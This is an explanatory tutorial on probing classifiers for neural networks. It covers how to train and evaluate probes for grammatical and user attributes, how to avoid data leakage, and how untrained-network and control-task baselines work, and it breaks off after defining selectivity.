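# Probing neural network units for grammatical and social information, and what the results show

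## What a probe is and what question it asks

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of an input from an artificial neural network's internal activity. The input might be a sentence, and the property might be a word's part of speech or the writer's age. Researchers train the probe on examples whose answers they know, without changing the network, and then measure how often the probe is right on new examples. Probes are also called "probing classifiers", "diagnostic classifiers" and, in neuroscience, "decoders".

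Researchers took up probing because the inside of a neural network is hard to interpret. A translation system, for example, computes thousands of unlabelled numbers between taking in a sentence and producing its translation. The quality of the translations shows how well the whole system works, but it doesn't directly measure whether those numbers distinguish singular nouns from plural ones. A probe measures one simple property like this at a time. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the field, Belinkov (2021) gives the difficulty of interpreting networks as a main motive for the early work.

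### Units, layers and representations

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its smallest part is the unit, or neuron. A unit receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The result is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit receives 0.5 and −1, its weights are 2 and 1, and its bias is 0.3. The sum is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + 0.3 = 0.3. If the curve is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the activation is about 0.29. Training adjusts the network's weights and biases over many examples until the outputs are good enough.

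Units sit in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. The layers between input and output are the hidden ones. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, worked with networks small enough to write down in full. These were recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one word at a time, and each had a single hidden layer of 15 units. In the simplest version the layer's activations at step t are

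h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

Here x_t is the list of numbers that represents the current word, h_{t−1} holds the layer's activations from one word earlier, W and U are tables of weights, and b holds the biases. The term U h_{t−1} gives the network its memory. The 15 activations form a vector, h_t, which is the network's representation of the sequence so far. Current language models use a different design, the transformer, which produces a vector with thousands of entries for every word or word fragment at every layer. A researcher probing a transformer therefore has to choose a layer and a position in the text.

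Probing is done on a frozen network, one whose weights no longer change. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Each probe learns its own weights, but Alain and Bengio block its training signal from flowing back into the network, so probing does not change the network.

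A network computes a representation h from an input x. A probe is a function g that takes h and outputs a prediction, g(h), of some property z of the input. The property can be unrelated to the network's own task. In Belinkov's example, the network predicts the sentiment of a text, while the probe predicts parts of speech from the same h.

The most common choice for g is a linear probe, which bases its answer only on a weighted sum of the activations. To tell plural from singular, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and answers "plural" if the total passes a threshold. With more than two classes, it computes one total per class. Alain and Bengio write this as g(h) = softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are now the probe's parameters and softmax turns the totals into probabilities that sum to one. As *LPASS* (2025), a study of language models that detect software vulnerabilities,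 describes, researchers typically fit one such probe after each layer. They can then see how a property's score changes with depth.

In Belinkov's notation, the resulting score depends on the probe, the network, the data used to train the network, and the labelled examples used to train the probe. Changing any of these may change the score, so it never measures the network alone.

### The hypothesis comes before the measurement

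Alain and Bengio describe inserting probes as a way to ask, "Is there any information about factor ____" in this part of the model? The researcher chooses the factor before looking at any activations and labels every example with its correct value. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) includes this in its definition of a probe, in which the target features are defined independently of the system under study. Other methods start with the activations. Clustering groups similar activations, and a sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a large number of recurring patterns. The researcher then finds out what the groups or patterns correspond to, if anything.

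Hupkes and colleagues tried the open-ended approach first. They trained networks to solve bracketed sums spelled out in words, then plotted one network's activations as it processed a few of them. Two of its 15 units changed sharply whenever the sum switched between adding and subtracting, but one of the two had almost no weight in the output layer, so it had little direct effect on the output. Inspection by eye also misses anything spread across several units, and it becomes impractical as networks grow.

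Hupkes and colleagues tested two possible ways a neural network might solve sums with nested brackets. The recursive strategy finishes each bracket separately and stores the intermediate results, while the cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression. The two require different numbers in memory at the same moment. For example, after the word "three" in (five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)), the recursive strategy has −1, the value of the current bracket, while the cumulative strategy has 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Hupkes and colleagues calculated both series of values and trained a linear probe to predict each from the network's hidden layer. On 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and at 0.52 with the recursive ones.

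This is good evidence against the recursive account but only moderately good evidence for the cumulative one. The cumulative probe did poorly on sums whose brackets all close at the end, and its predictions changed smoothly where the true running total stays constant and then jumps. The researchers concluded that the network followed a strategy roughly like the cumulative one. Researchers can use probes to rank hypotheses they have already thought of, but probing doesn't generate better ones. Even when a probe scores well, the network may be tracking another quantity that is correlated with z.

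### Grammatical and social properties

Three grammatical properties recur in the probing literature. Part of speech is a word's grammatical class, such as noun, verb or adjective. In "They record every meeting", the word "record" is a verb, but it can also be a noun. Grammatical number is the difference between singular and plural, and agreement is the rule that a verb must match its subject in number. In "The letters from the lawyer arrive on Monday", the verb "arrive" agrees with "letters", not the nearer noun "lawyer". Such sentences are therefore useful for testing whether a network represents sentence structure or only matches the verb to the nearest noun.

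Linguists show dependency relations by drawing a sentence as a tree in which an arc connects each word to the word it depends on. In "The committee rejected the proposal", an arc runs from "rejected" to "proposal", and its type is "object". Dependency labelling, one of the tasks in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), means assigning the right type to each arc.

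The social properties concern people. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the conversational model Llama-2-Chat, as Garg recounts in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026). A message such as "My granddaughter had to show me how to open this chat" suggests an older user. Another social property is political outlook, the writer's position on some scale, often from left to right. "The state should tax large fortunes far more heavily" suggests a position towards the left.

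Labels for these properties are harder to get than labels for grammar. A linguist can identify the part of speech of "record" by reading the sentence, but nobody can determine a writer's age that way, since the sentence about the granddaughter could come from a person of 45 or from somebody playing a part. The researcher has to get the label from outside the text or produce text to fit the label. The study by Chen and colleagues used role-play conversations written to reveal the attribute.

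### From brain scans to language models

Probing began in brain research. Researchers using imaging had long asked where activity rises or falls during a task. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), analyzing patterns of activity across many small volumes of tissue at once let them ask what information the activity contains. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the standard example, a linear decoder that takes a pattern of brain responses and returns "cat" or "dog". It has the same form as the linear probe above, but its input is measured brain responses instead of activations.

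According to Belinkov, the first studies of language of this kind date from 2015 and used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers on six kinds of embedding in seven languages to predict a word's part of speech, dependency label, gender, case, number and tense from its vector alone. He compared each classifier's accuracy with that of always guessing the most frequent class and with an approximate upper limit. The limit exists because a word like "put" has the same vector in the present and past tense, so a classifier must predict the same tense for both. The better embeddings came close to this limit, and they captured part of speech best.

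In the same year, *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) predicted facts about countries and cities from the vectors of their names. For yes-or-no facts about countries absent from the training data, such as membership of the World Bank, accuracy was 0.90, against 0.86 for guessing the majority answer and 0.96 for the paper's upper bound. The classifier predicted international calling codes very well but did worse than the baseline on the numeric country codes of the standards body ISO. Calling codes follow geography (those beginning with 2 are in Africa), whereas ISO codes run roughly in alphabetical order. A vector that reflects where a country lies is enough to predict its calling code, so the probe's success does not show that the vector contains the code itself.

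Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) probed the hidden states of a translation network instead of fixed vectors. Unlike older translation systems, the network had no grammar built in, so they asked what syntax it had learned, and how much. Other groups probed vectors that represented whole sentences. At about the same time, Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image recognition. They used linear probes to predict an image's category from different layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The error fell almost without interruption, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they probed.

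### Decodable, computed, used

Researchers have described a good probe score as a sign of a representation's quality, of how readable its information is, or of how extractable that information is. Belinkov notes that they often use these terms without defining them precisely. The terms cover three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that some probe predicts z from h better than chance on data outside its training set. How much this shows depends on the data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that if a decoder can tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog, it shows only that the two pictures produce different responses, which is true even in the retina. Success with new cats and dogs would be more informative, but a sufficiently powerful decoder might manage that from retinal signals too. Neuroscientists call this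 problem "decoding from the retina". Ivanova and colleagues note that decoding objects from retinal signals does not mean that object recognition happens in the retina.

A stronger claim is that the network computed something beyond what the text gives away. Taken literally, this looks impossible, because the network computes h from x and nothing else about this particular input. So h can contain no more information about z than x does: I(h; z) ≤ I(x; z), where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. But a network can put information into a more convenient form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the same image file printed as rows of code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. The claim about computation must therefore be judged against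 simple ways of getting the answer from the text, such as counting words and short sequences of characters.

In Garg's comparisons, a classifier that used only such counts predicted the user attributes of the Llama-2-Chat conversations with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98. The published probes, which could draw on the whole network, scored 0.94 to 0.98. These scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user, because the counts explain them just as well. The gap was much larger for predicting whether a statement is true. When both methods were trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the counts scored 0.49, no better than chance, and the probes scored 0.97.

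The remaining claim is that the network uses the information, meaning that removing or altering it would change the output in the predicted way. *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of teaching slides by Potts, describes a network small enough to check by hand. It receives three numbers a, b and c, and has three hidden units. The first computes a + b, the second computes a + b + c, and the third copies c. The output gives the second unit a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe finds a + b in the first unit and c in the third with perfect accuracy. Setting both of those units to zero still leaves the output at 6, so the network does not use them to compute the sum, even though the probe's results suggest that it adds a and b first and then adds c.

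Kriegeskorte and Douglas reserve "represent" for this stronger case, in which a pattern of activity serves to pass information to later stages that act on it. Machine-learning researchers call h a representation whether or not anything downstream depends on it. This difference in usage makes it easy to mistake decodable information for information the network uses. Showing that the network uses it requires intervening on the activations, which a probe alone does not do.

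Whether a network uses information is also separate from whether it did any complex computation to get it. A chatbot might give simpler instructions to anyone who mentions a granddaughter, which would be using information about age that a word count could have found just as easily. Another network might work out the subject of a long sentence by a method that no word count could reproduce, and then produce an output that doesn't depend on the subject.

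## Running a probe: from hypothesis to score

Claims about what a network's activations contain start from a score, and the researcher makes half a dozen choices to produce it. Some of these choices can change the score by 15 points or more without any change to the network.

### Stating the hypothesis and choosing labels

A hypothesis should name the property, the place in the network and the kind of probe, because a claim like "the network knows grammar" is too vague to test. For example, a hypothesis might be that a linear probe on layer 12, applied at the last word before the verb, can classify the subject as singular or plural, even for nouns absent from the probe's training data. This hypothesis fails if the probe does no better on new nouns than a probe trained on shuffled labels.

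Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether 25 language models have a general representation that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They said it would count against this hypothesis if a probe trained on one kind of error failed to detect others, or if it detected properties that merely tend to accompany grammaticality, such as the plausibility of the event described. They also tested the probes at a position where they should fail. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears at "likes", so there is nothing to detect one word earlier. At that position the probes scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above probes trained on shuffled labels. Li and Kim therefore counted a result as a success only if it was statistically significant and beat the shuffled-label probes by at least 5 points.

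Labels for grammar usually come from annotated text. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, built 247 tasks in 42 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts with the grammar of each word marked. Each example has a sentence, a target word and a label. In "I read your letter yesterday", the target is "read" and the label is "past".

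The alternative to annotated text is to generate sentences from templates. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, combined 20 nouns, each in singular and plural, with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". This gave 320 sentence openings like "The keys to the cabinet", half of them with a plural subject. The noun nearest the verb is always singular, so the probe can't use it to predict the subject's number. Annotated text is more varied, but templates make this balance easy.

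Errors in the labels limit a probe's score. If one writer in ten has reported the wrong age group, a probe that always predicts the true age group will score about 90%.

### Choosing the layer and position, and extracting the activations

A transformer's tokens are words or fragments of words, so a long word may have several vectors. Acs and colleagues compared the first fragment with the last and found the last better on 98% of their tasks. The last fragment is preferable in models that process text from left to right because the vector at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the first fragment's vector cannot reflect a plural ending that comes later.

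Probing for a property of a whole text, such as its writer's age, requires one vector per text. This is usually either the final token's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors, which is called mean pooling. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) probed seven models for the proficiency of language learners, based on essays they had written. It used the final token for models that read from left to right and mean pooling for models that read in both directions. Averaging can hide a property that only one token reveals, since that token contributes only 1/200 of the mean in a 200-token text.

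The token position also affects what a good score means. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe to predict how a model would respond to questions about conflicting values. It took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe could not get the answer from the response itself.

Acs and colleagues fit a single probe that learns a weighted average of all layers, instead of one probe per layer. This avoids having to choose a layer but gives less information about where the property is. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) advises against relying on the last layer and reports gains of up to 0.06 in AUC from trying every layer. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

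When a researcher tries every layer, the best score is partly luck. Suppose 32 layers contain no information about a two-way property, and each is tested on 200 examples. If the scores were independent, the best layer would reach about 57% accuracy on average. Scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, chose its layers on validation data without using the final test data, and warned that the chosen layer's validation score is not independent confirmation.

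The researcher runs each text through the frozen network once and saves the chosen vectors. Many researchers then rescale each unit to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, because activations can be much larger in some units than in others. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas those of Llama-3-8B stayed around 30 to 40. The means and standard deviations must come from the training examples alone, or information about the test examples leaks into the probe's input.

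### Splitting the data

The researcher splits the examples into three sets. The probe learns its weights from the training set, the researcher uses the development set to choose the layer and other settings, and the test set gives the reported score. When examples are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once.

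Randomly splitting the sentences into training and test sets is not enough if the same words appear in both. A language model's vectors usually contain enough information to identify the word, so a probe can learn that "letters" is plural and "lawyer" is singular as two separate facts. It will then do well on new sentences with the same nouns, but only because it has memorized the number of each noun.

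*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measured this effect in a network that translates Czech into English. The researchers split their training sentences randomly into two halves and trained a part-of-speech probe on only one. They then compared its accuracy on test words found only in that half with its accuracy on words found only in the other. Because words fall into the two groups at random, any consistent gap comes from having seen the word in training. For fixed word embeddings and a linear probe trained on 50 sentences, accuracy was 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences, the gap was still 5.4 points. For the encoder's context-dependent vectors, the gap never exceeded 5 points, and it disappeared for a linear probe with the most training data.

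The remedy is to split by word type, so that every occurrence of a word falls into the same set, as Acs and colleagues did for their target words. Variants of a word also belong in the same set, as He and colleagues found when they probed the vectors in a model's output layer for 35 categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals. Under a random split, 37% of the test items belonging to a category had a variant in the training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". Grouping the variants lowered the median score from 0.874 to 0.841. The score for one category, nouns for relations, fell to exactly 0.5, or chance, so its earlier score had come entirely from variants. In their test of subject number, He and colleagues kept all sentences with the same noun in the same set.

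For social properties, all of a person's posts need to be in the same set, either training or test. They share favourite topics and turns of phrase, and they all have the same label. Otherwise, a classifier can recognise the person from the training posts and repeat the label on the test posts. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) splits its data by author for this reason.

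The clearest measurements of the effect come from classifiers of voices and eyes. They are not probes of frozen language models, but they can exploit the same shortcut:

- He and Beigi (2026), in *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, trained a model to recognise six foreign accents in English. It scored 100% when the test recordings came from speakers it had already heard and 81.4% on new speakers.
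- *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (2017) predicted gender from images of the eye. Accuracy was 77% on a dataset that allowed the same people in training and test, and 61% on one that did not.
- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) retrained models that recognise emotion in speech and found losses of 6.9 to 63.1 points when the test speakers were new.

Splitting by person does not always lower accuracy much. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.862 on a set of face photographs whether or not the same people appeared in training and test. The set has about 10,000 people with roughly 20 photographs each, whereas the accent data has 24 speakers with more than 1,100 recordings each. Memorising individuals helps more when there are few of them and each appears often, which probably explains much of the difference. Most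 text datasets fall in between, so splitting by person is the safer default.

Some claims need an even stricter split. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan combined nine collections of learner essays, which differed in language, topic and typical proficiency level. They measured how well the probes' predictions agreed with the true levels using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The average over all their probes was 0.587 when the test essays came from the same collections as the training essays, and 0.379 when the test collection was excluded from training. A claim about proficiency in general needs the second figure, because the first would support only a claim about these nine collections.

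### Three kinds of probe

The most common linear probe for a two-way property is logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum of activations into a probability p that the label z is 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here w holds one weight per unit, w · h is the weighted sum of the activations in h, and b is the bias. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the w and b that make the average cross-entropy loss as small as possible. For one example the loss is

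L = −[z log₂ p + (1 − z) log₂(1 − p)]

The loss on each example is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The loss is near zero for a confident correct answer, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and many bits for a confident wrong answer. Researchers usually add a penalty, λ‖w‖², to discourage large weights, and choose its strength, λ, on the development set.

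The difference-of-means probe, also called the mass-mean probe, needs no gradual training. The researcher averages the representations of each class, giving μ₁ and μ₀, and subtracts:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe outputs 1 if θ · h is greater than θ · (μ₁ + μ₀)/2, the midpoint between the two projected class means. Li and Kim first subtract the overall mean from the representations, so their threshold is 0. Because the probe only computes averages, it has little capacity to fit noise in the data. But it ignores correlations between units, so it can miss a better dividing line that logistic regression would find.

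A one-hidden-layer probe is a small neural network:

g(h) = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe draw curved or bent boundaries. Li and Subramani used 64 hidden units, and Acs and colleagues typically used 50. Such a probe has many more adjustable numbers than a linear one. For a representation with 768 units, logistic regression has 769 adjustable numbers, while a probe with 20 hidden units has 15,401.

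### An example with two units

Suppose a network has two units and a researcher wants to know whether they distinguish singular from plural nouns. The training set has two singular nouns, with activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), and two plural nouns, with activations (−1, 1) and (−3, 1).

The singular mean is (2, 1) and the plural mean is (−2, 1), so the difference of means is

θ = (2, 1) − (−2, 1) = (4, 0)

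The point halfway between the means is (0, 1), so the threshold is 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The probe therefore predicts "singular" whenever the first unit's activation is above zero. The second unit has no effect because its weight is 0.

A new singular noun has the activations (0.5, 4). Its score is 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 = 2, which is above 0, so the probe correctly classifies the noun as singular. The second activation is far from anything in the training data, but it has no effect because its weight is zero.

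A logistic probe with weights (1, 0) and no bias, where z = 1 means singular, gives the same noun a weighted sum of 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. The answer is again correct, but the loss is −log₂ 0.62, or about 0.68 bits, only a little better than the 1 bit for a coin toss, because the noun lies close to the boundary. For the training example (3, 1), the loss is just 0.07 bits. Both answers count equally towards accuracy, but the loss is lower when the probe gives the correct label a higher probability.

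The example also shows why the penalty on large weights matters. Weights of (10, 0) classify the training examples as well as (1, 0) and reduce the average training loss from 0.26 bits to almost zero. Even larger weights would reduce it further, so without a penalty there is no best solution. But if a new singular noun had a first activation of −0.5, the loss on it would be 1.4 bits with weights (1, 0) and 7.2 bits with weights (10, 0).

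A second danger is that the training data don't show how the second unit varies with number, because it is always 1. A probe with weights (1, −0.5) also gets all four training examples right, but it gives the new noun a score of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and so classifies it as plural. Real representations have thousands of units, so there are far more ways for this to happen. *From Behavior to Mechanism* had 8,192 activations per example but only 100 examples, and notes that a probe in this situation will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. The researchers penalised large weights and chose the strength of the penalty by a second round of cross-validation inside each training set. They also repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels, to measure how it scores when there is no signal.

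### Simple or complex probes

The main argument for a linear probe is that it adds little computation. A high score means that the information was already in a form that is easy to extract. The network's next layer could extract it in the same way, since it also starts by computing weighted sums. Hupkes and colleagues warned that a more complex classifier might infer features that the network does not use.

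However, a network may encode a property in a way that no weighted sum of activations can detect. Suppose singular nouns have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and plural nouns have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates the classes. A probe with two hidden units can compute ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−h₁ − h₂), which is 2 for every singular noun and 0 for every plural one. A researcher who tried only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the two units carry no information about number. Belinkov reports that some researchers recommend the most complex probe available for estimating all the information present.

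For grammatical endings, the choice between linear and non-linear probes has made little difference so far. Li and Subramani predicted properties such as number and tense from English models. Their linear probes scored about 0.9 to 1.0 at nearly every layer, and their probes with a hidden layer followed the same pattern. Acs and colleagues also found that linear and non-linear probes performed similarly. For learner proficiency, the best classifier with a hidden layer on the largest Qwen3 model reached a kappa of 0.740, and the best logistic regression reached 0.728.

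Complex probes can do worse than linear ones when data are scarce. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, two kinds of non-linear probe had median AUCs 0.068 and 0.015 below the linear probe's at the sample sizes typical of bias audits. It is sensible to fit the linear probe first and then test whether adding a hidden layer improves the score on unseen data. Any improvement then needs a selectivity check, since a larger probe is also better at memorising.

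### Scoring the test set

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is easy to interpret when the classes are equally common. Acs and colleagues let the largest class be up to three times the size of the smallest, so on a two-way task a probe could reach 75% by always choosing the more common class.

The learner essays show why unequal classes need another measure. Of the 6,049 essays, 2,073 are at the intermediate level B1, so always answering "B1" gives an accuracy of 34%. Macro F1 exposes this strategy. For each class, precision P is the share of the probe's answers for that class that are correct, recall R is the share of the class's examples that the probe finds, and

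F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Here B1 has a precision of 0.34 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.51. The other four classes have an F1 of 0, so the average is 0.10. Balanced accuracy, the average recall over classes, also weights all classes equally and would be 0.20.

A score also needs a margin of error. For accuracy a on n independent test examples, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

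a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n)

An accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94% on 200 examples, and about 89% to 91% on 4,096. If several examples come from the same person or noun, they are not independent and the true interval is wider. The researcher can estimate it by repeatedly resampling people or nouns, keeping all the examples from each one together.

Repeating the training with different random seeds measures the variation that comes from the probe's random starting weights or from the choice of training examples. Acs and colleagues averaged 10 runs, and Li and Kim used 100, each with a different random sample of training sentences. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) lists syntax-probe scores for seven models with three seeds each. One model scored 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625, so a single run could have suggested either a weak signal or none. Another scored 0.625 all three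 times. Every score in the list is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a test set of only 48 examples. With a test set that small, the confidence interval around 0.625 would run from about 0.49 to 0.76, even though the three seeds agree.

### How many examples are enough

The answer depends on the size of the difference that the researcher wants to detect. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, studied comparisons between two set-ups on the same task, such as two networks or two probes. They used McNemar's test, which looks only at examples that one set-up gets right and the other gets wrong. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of such examples in each direction, the test computes

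χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. With 30 examples in one direction and 15 in the other, χ² is 225/45 = 5, so the difference is significant. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from their test data and counted how often the difference was significant. This proportion is the test's power, and they required it to be at least 0.8.

The first comparison was between the language model BERT and a copy damaged by further training on scrambled text. In most samples, the two differed by roughly 13 points at detecting swapped words, and 256 test examples were enough to establish the difference. BERT's advantage over the older GloVe word embeddings at predicting tense was only 1 to 5 points. For that comparison, 1,024 test examples were too few and 4,096 were enough. Training used four times as many examples as testing, so the tense comparison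 needed over 20,000 in total. A logistic regression probe and a probe with a 20-unit hidden layer differed by only 1 or 2 points at detecting swapped words, and even 16,384 test examples were too few to show reliably which was better.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for planning a study. The researcher runs a small pilot, takes half the observed difference as the acceptable error ε, and computes the number of training examples:

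n = 2 ln(2|F| / δ) / ε²

Here |F| is the number of different probes that the computer could represent, and δ is the accepted risk of a larger error. For a pilot difference of 8.8 points, they arrive at about 50,000 examples. However, they count the possible probes as 2³² × 769, multiplying the number of values one weight can take by the number of weights. The correct number of combinations is (2³²)⁷⁶⁹, for which the formula gives more than 17 million examples, a figure too large to be useful for planning a study. The simulations do not depend on the formula, so they are the better guide.

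Sample size matters just as much when a probe finds nothing. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* recommends reporting a negative result as underpowered if the study had too little data to detect a realistic effect.

### Common faults and their signs

A suspiciously high score often means that training and test examples overlap. One check is to run the probe with both a random and a grouped split, since the gap between the two scores estimates how much the overlap raises the score. *Beyond Accuracy* lists two sources of overlap besides random splits: rescaling the data using the test examples, and making altered copies of recordings before splitting, so that versions of one recording end up in both the training and test sets.

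Duplicate activation vectors also inflate a probe's score when they fall in different folds. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), identical or nearly identical vectors brought the probe's AUC close to 1.0 even in a control comparison designed to contain no signal. The researchers removed the leak by keeping each cluster of duplicates in one fold.

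A score well below chance usually has a mechanical cause too. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of examples with nearly identical text and opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe then gave the test item the label of its near-copy, which was wrong, and accuracy was only 0.244. Keeping pairs together raised the score at the same layer to 0.56, and the best layer reached about 0.88. This kind of leak can also lead a researcher to choose the wrong layer.

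A score at chance may mean that the property is absent, or that the researcher fed the network malformed text or saved the wrong vectors. In the same study, a processing step twice added the special token that marks the start of a text. With this error, the probe's AUC on one Mistral model was 0.534, indistinguishable from chance. Correcting the error changed both the AUC and the choice of layer. A quick check is to probe for a property that must be present, such as whether the current word is "the". If that probe also fails, the fault is in the extraction.

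Perfect accuracy on the training set with near-chance accuracy on the test set suggests that the probe uses too many units for the number of examples. High accuracy with a low macro F1 means that the probe mostly predicts the most common class. If one layer scores far higher than neighbouring layers but loses that advantage on new data, its original score was probably high by chance.

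## Checking that the probe did not learn the task by itself

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so its score may partly reflect what it learned from them rather than what the network had already computed. Suppose a representation only identified the current word and its neighbours. From enough labelled sentences, a flexible probe could learn that "record" is a verb after "they" and a noun after "the". It would tag new sentences well, but the knowledge of grammar would be in the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its whole input.

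To check that the probe did not learn the task by itself, researchers can run the same probe on an untrained network or give the probe a task whose answers the network cannot contain.

### Probing an untrained network

If a probe scores as well on an untrained copy of a network, whose weights are still random, as on the trained network, the score is no evidence that training taught the network the property. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, made this comparison with LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that was standard in language processing before the transformer. They trained LSTMs on four tasks, including translation and language modelling (predicting the next word), and left others untrained. They trained a probe with 1,000 hidden units to predict parts of speech from each network's activations, using all of their labelled sentences,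 a tenth of them, or a hundredth.

| Labelled sentences used | Untrained LSTM | Best language model | Each word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network came within about three points of the best trained one. It also beat the strategy of giving each word its most frequent tag, so the probe must have got information about context from random weights. This is possible because a random recurrent network still mixes each word with the words before it, in the same way every time. Different contexts produce different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with which tags. Engineers use the same effect in reservoir computing, where they keep a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only a classifier on top.

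Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recovering the neighbouring words and memorising which tags go with which combinations. They tested this by training probes to name a nearby word, out of about 1,000 candidates, instead of a tag. Probes did better at this on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Probes on the trained networks therefore tagged better even though those networks preserved less about the exact words, which is good evidence that training had added something grammatical. The results with 1% of the data also support this. With so few sentences to memorise, the probe on the untrained network did worse than the most-frequent-tag strategy, while the probe on the language model lost only about two points.

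The gap was wider on a harder task, in which the probe chose among 1,327 categories that describe how a word combines with the rest of its sentence. With all the data, the best language model scored 93.1% and the untrained network 85.4%. Part of speech is a weak test of what a network has learned because it is largely predictable from the word alone.

Untrained networks are also a useful check on claims about differences between layers. In most of the trained LSTMs, part of speech was easier to predict from the first layer than from the second. The untrained LSTMs showed the same pattern (93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second), so it may come from the architecture rather than training.

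Similar results hold for vectors that represent whole sentences. *No Training Required* (2019) combined pre-trained word embeddings using only random parameters, and reported that the sentence encoders of the time gained "surprisingly little" over this. Because the word embeddings were already trained, comparison with this baseline shows only what a trained method of combining words adds. A researcher who reports a "random" baseline should therefore specify which weights were random.

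### Building a control task

An untrained network shows what a probe can do without learned representations, but it doesn't show how much the probe can memorise from the trained network. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. For part of speech, they work as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word, choosing common tags more often, as in the real data.
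3. Relabel the corpus, giving every occurrence of a word its random tag. If "run" draws the tag for numerals, every "run" becomes a numeral, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test sentences and subtract this from its accuracy on the real task.

The difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

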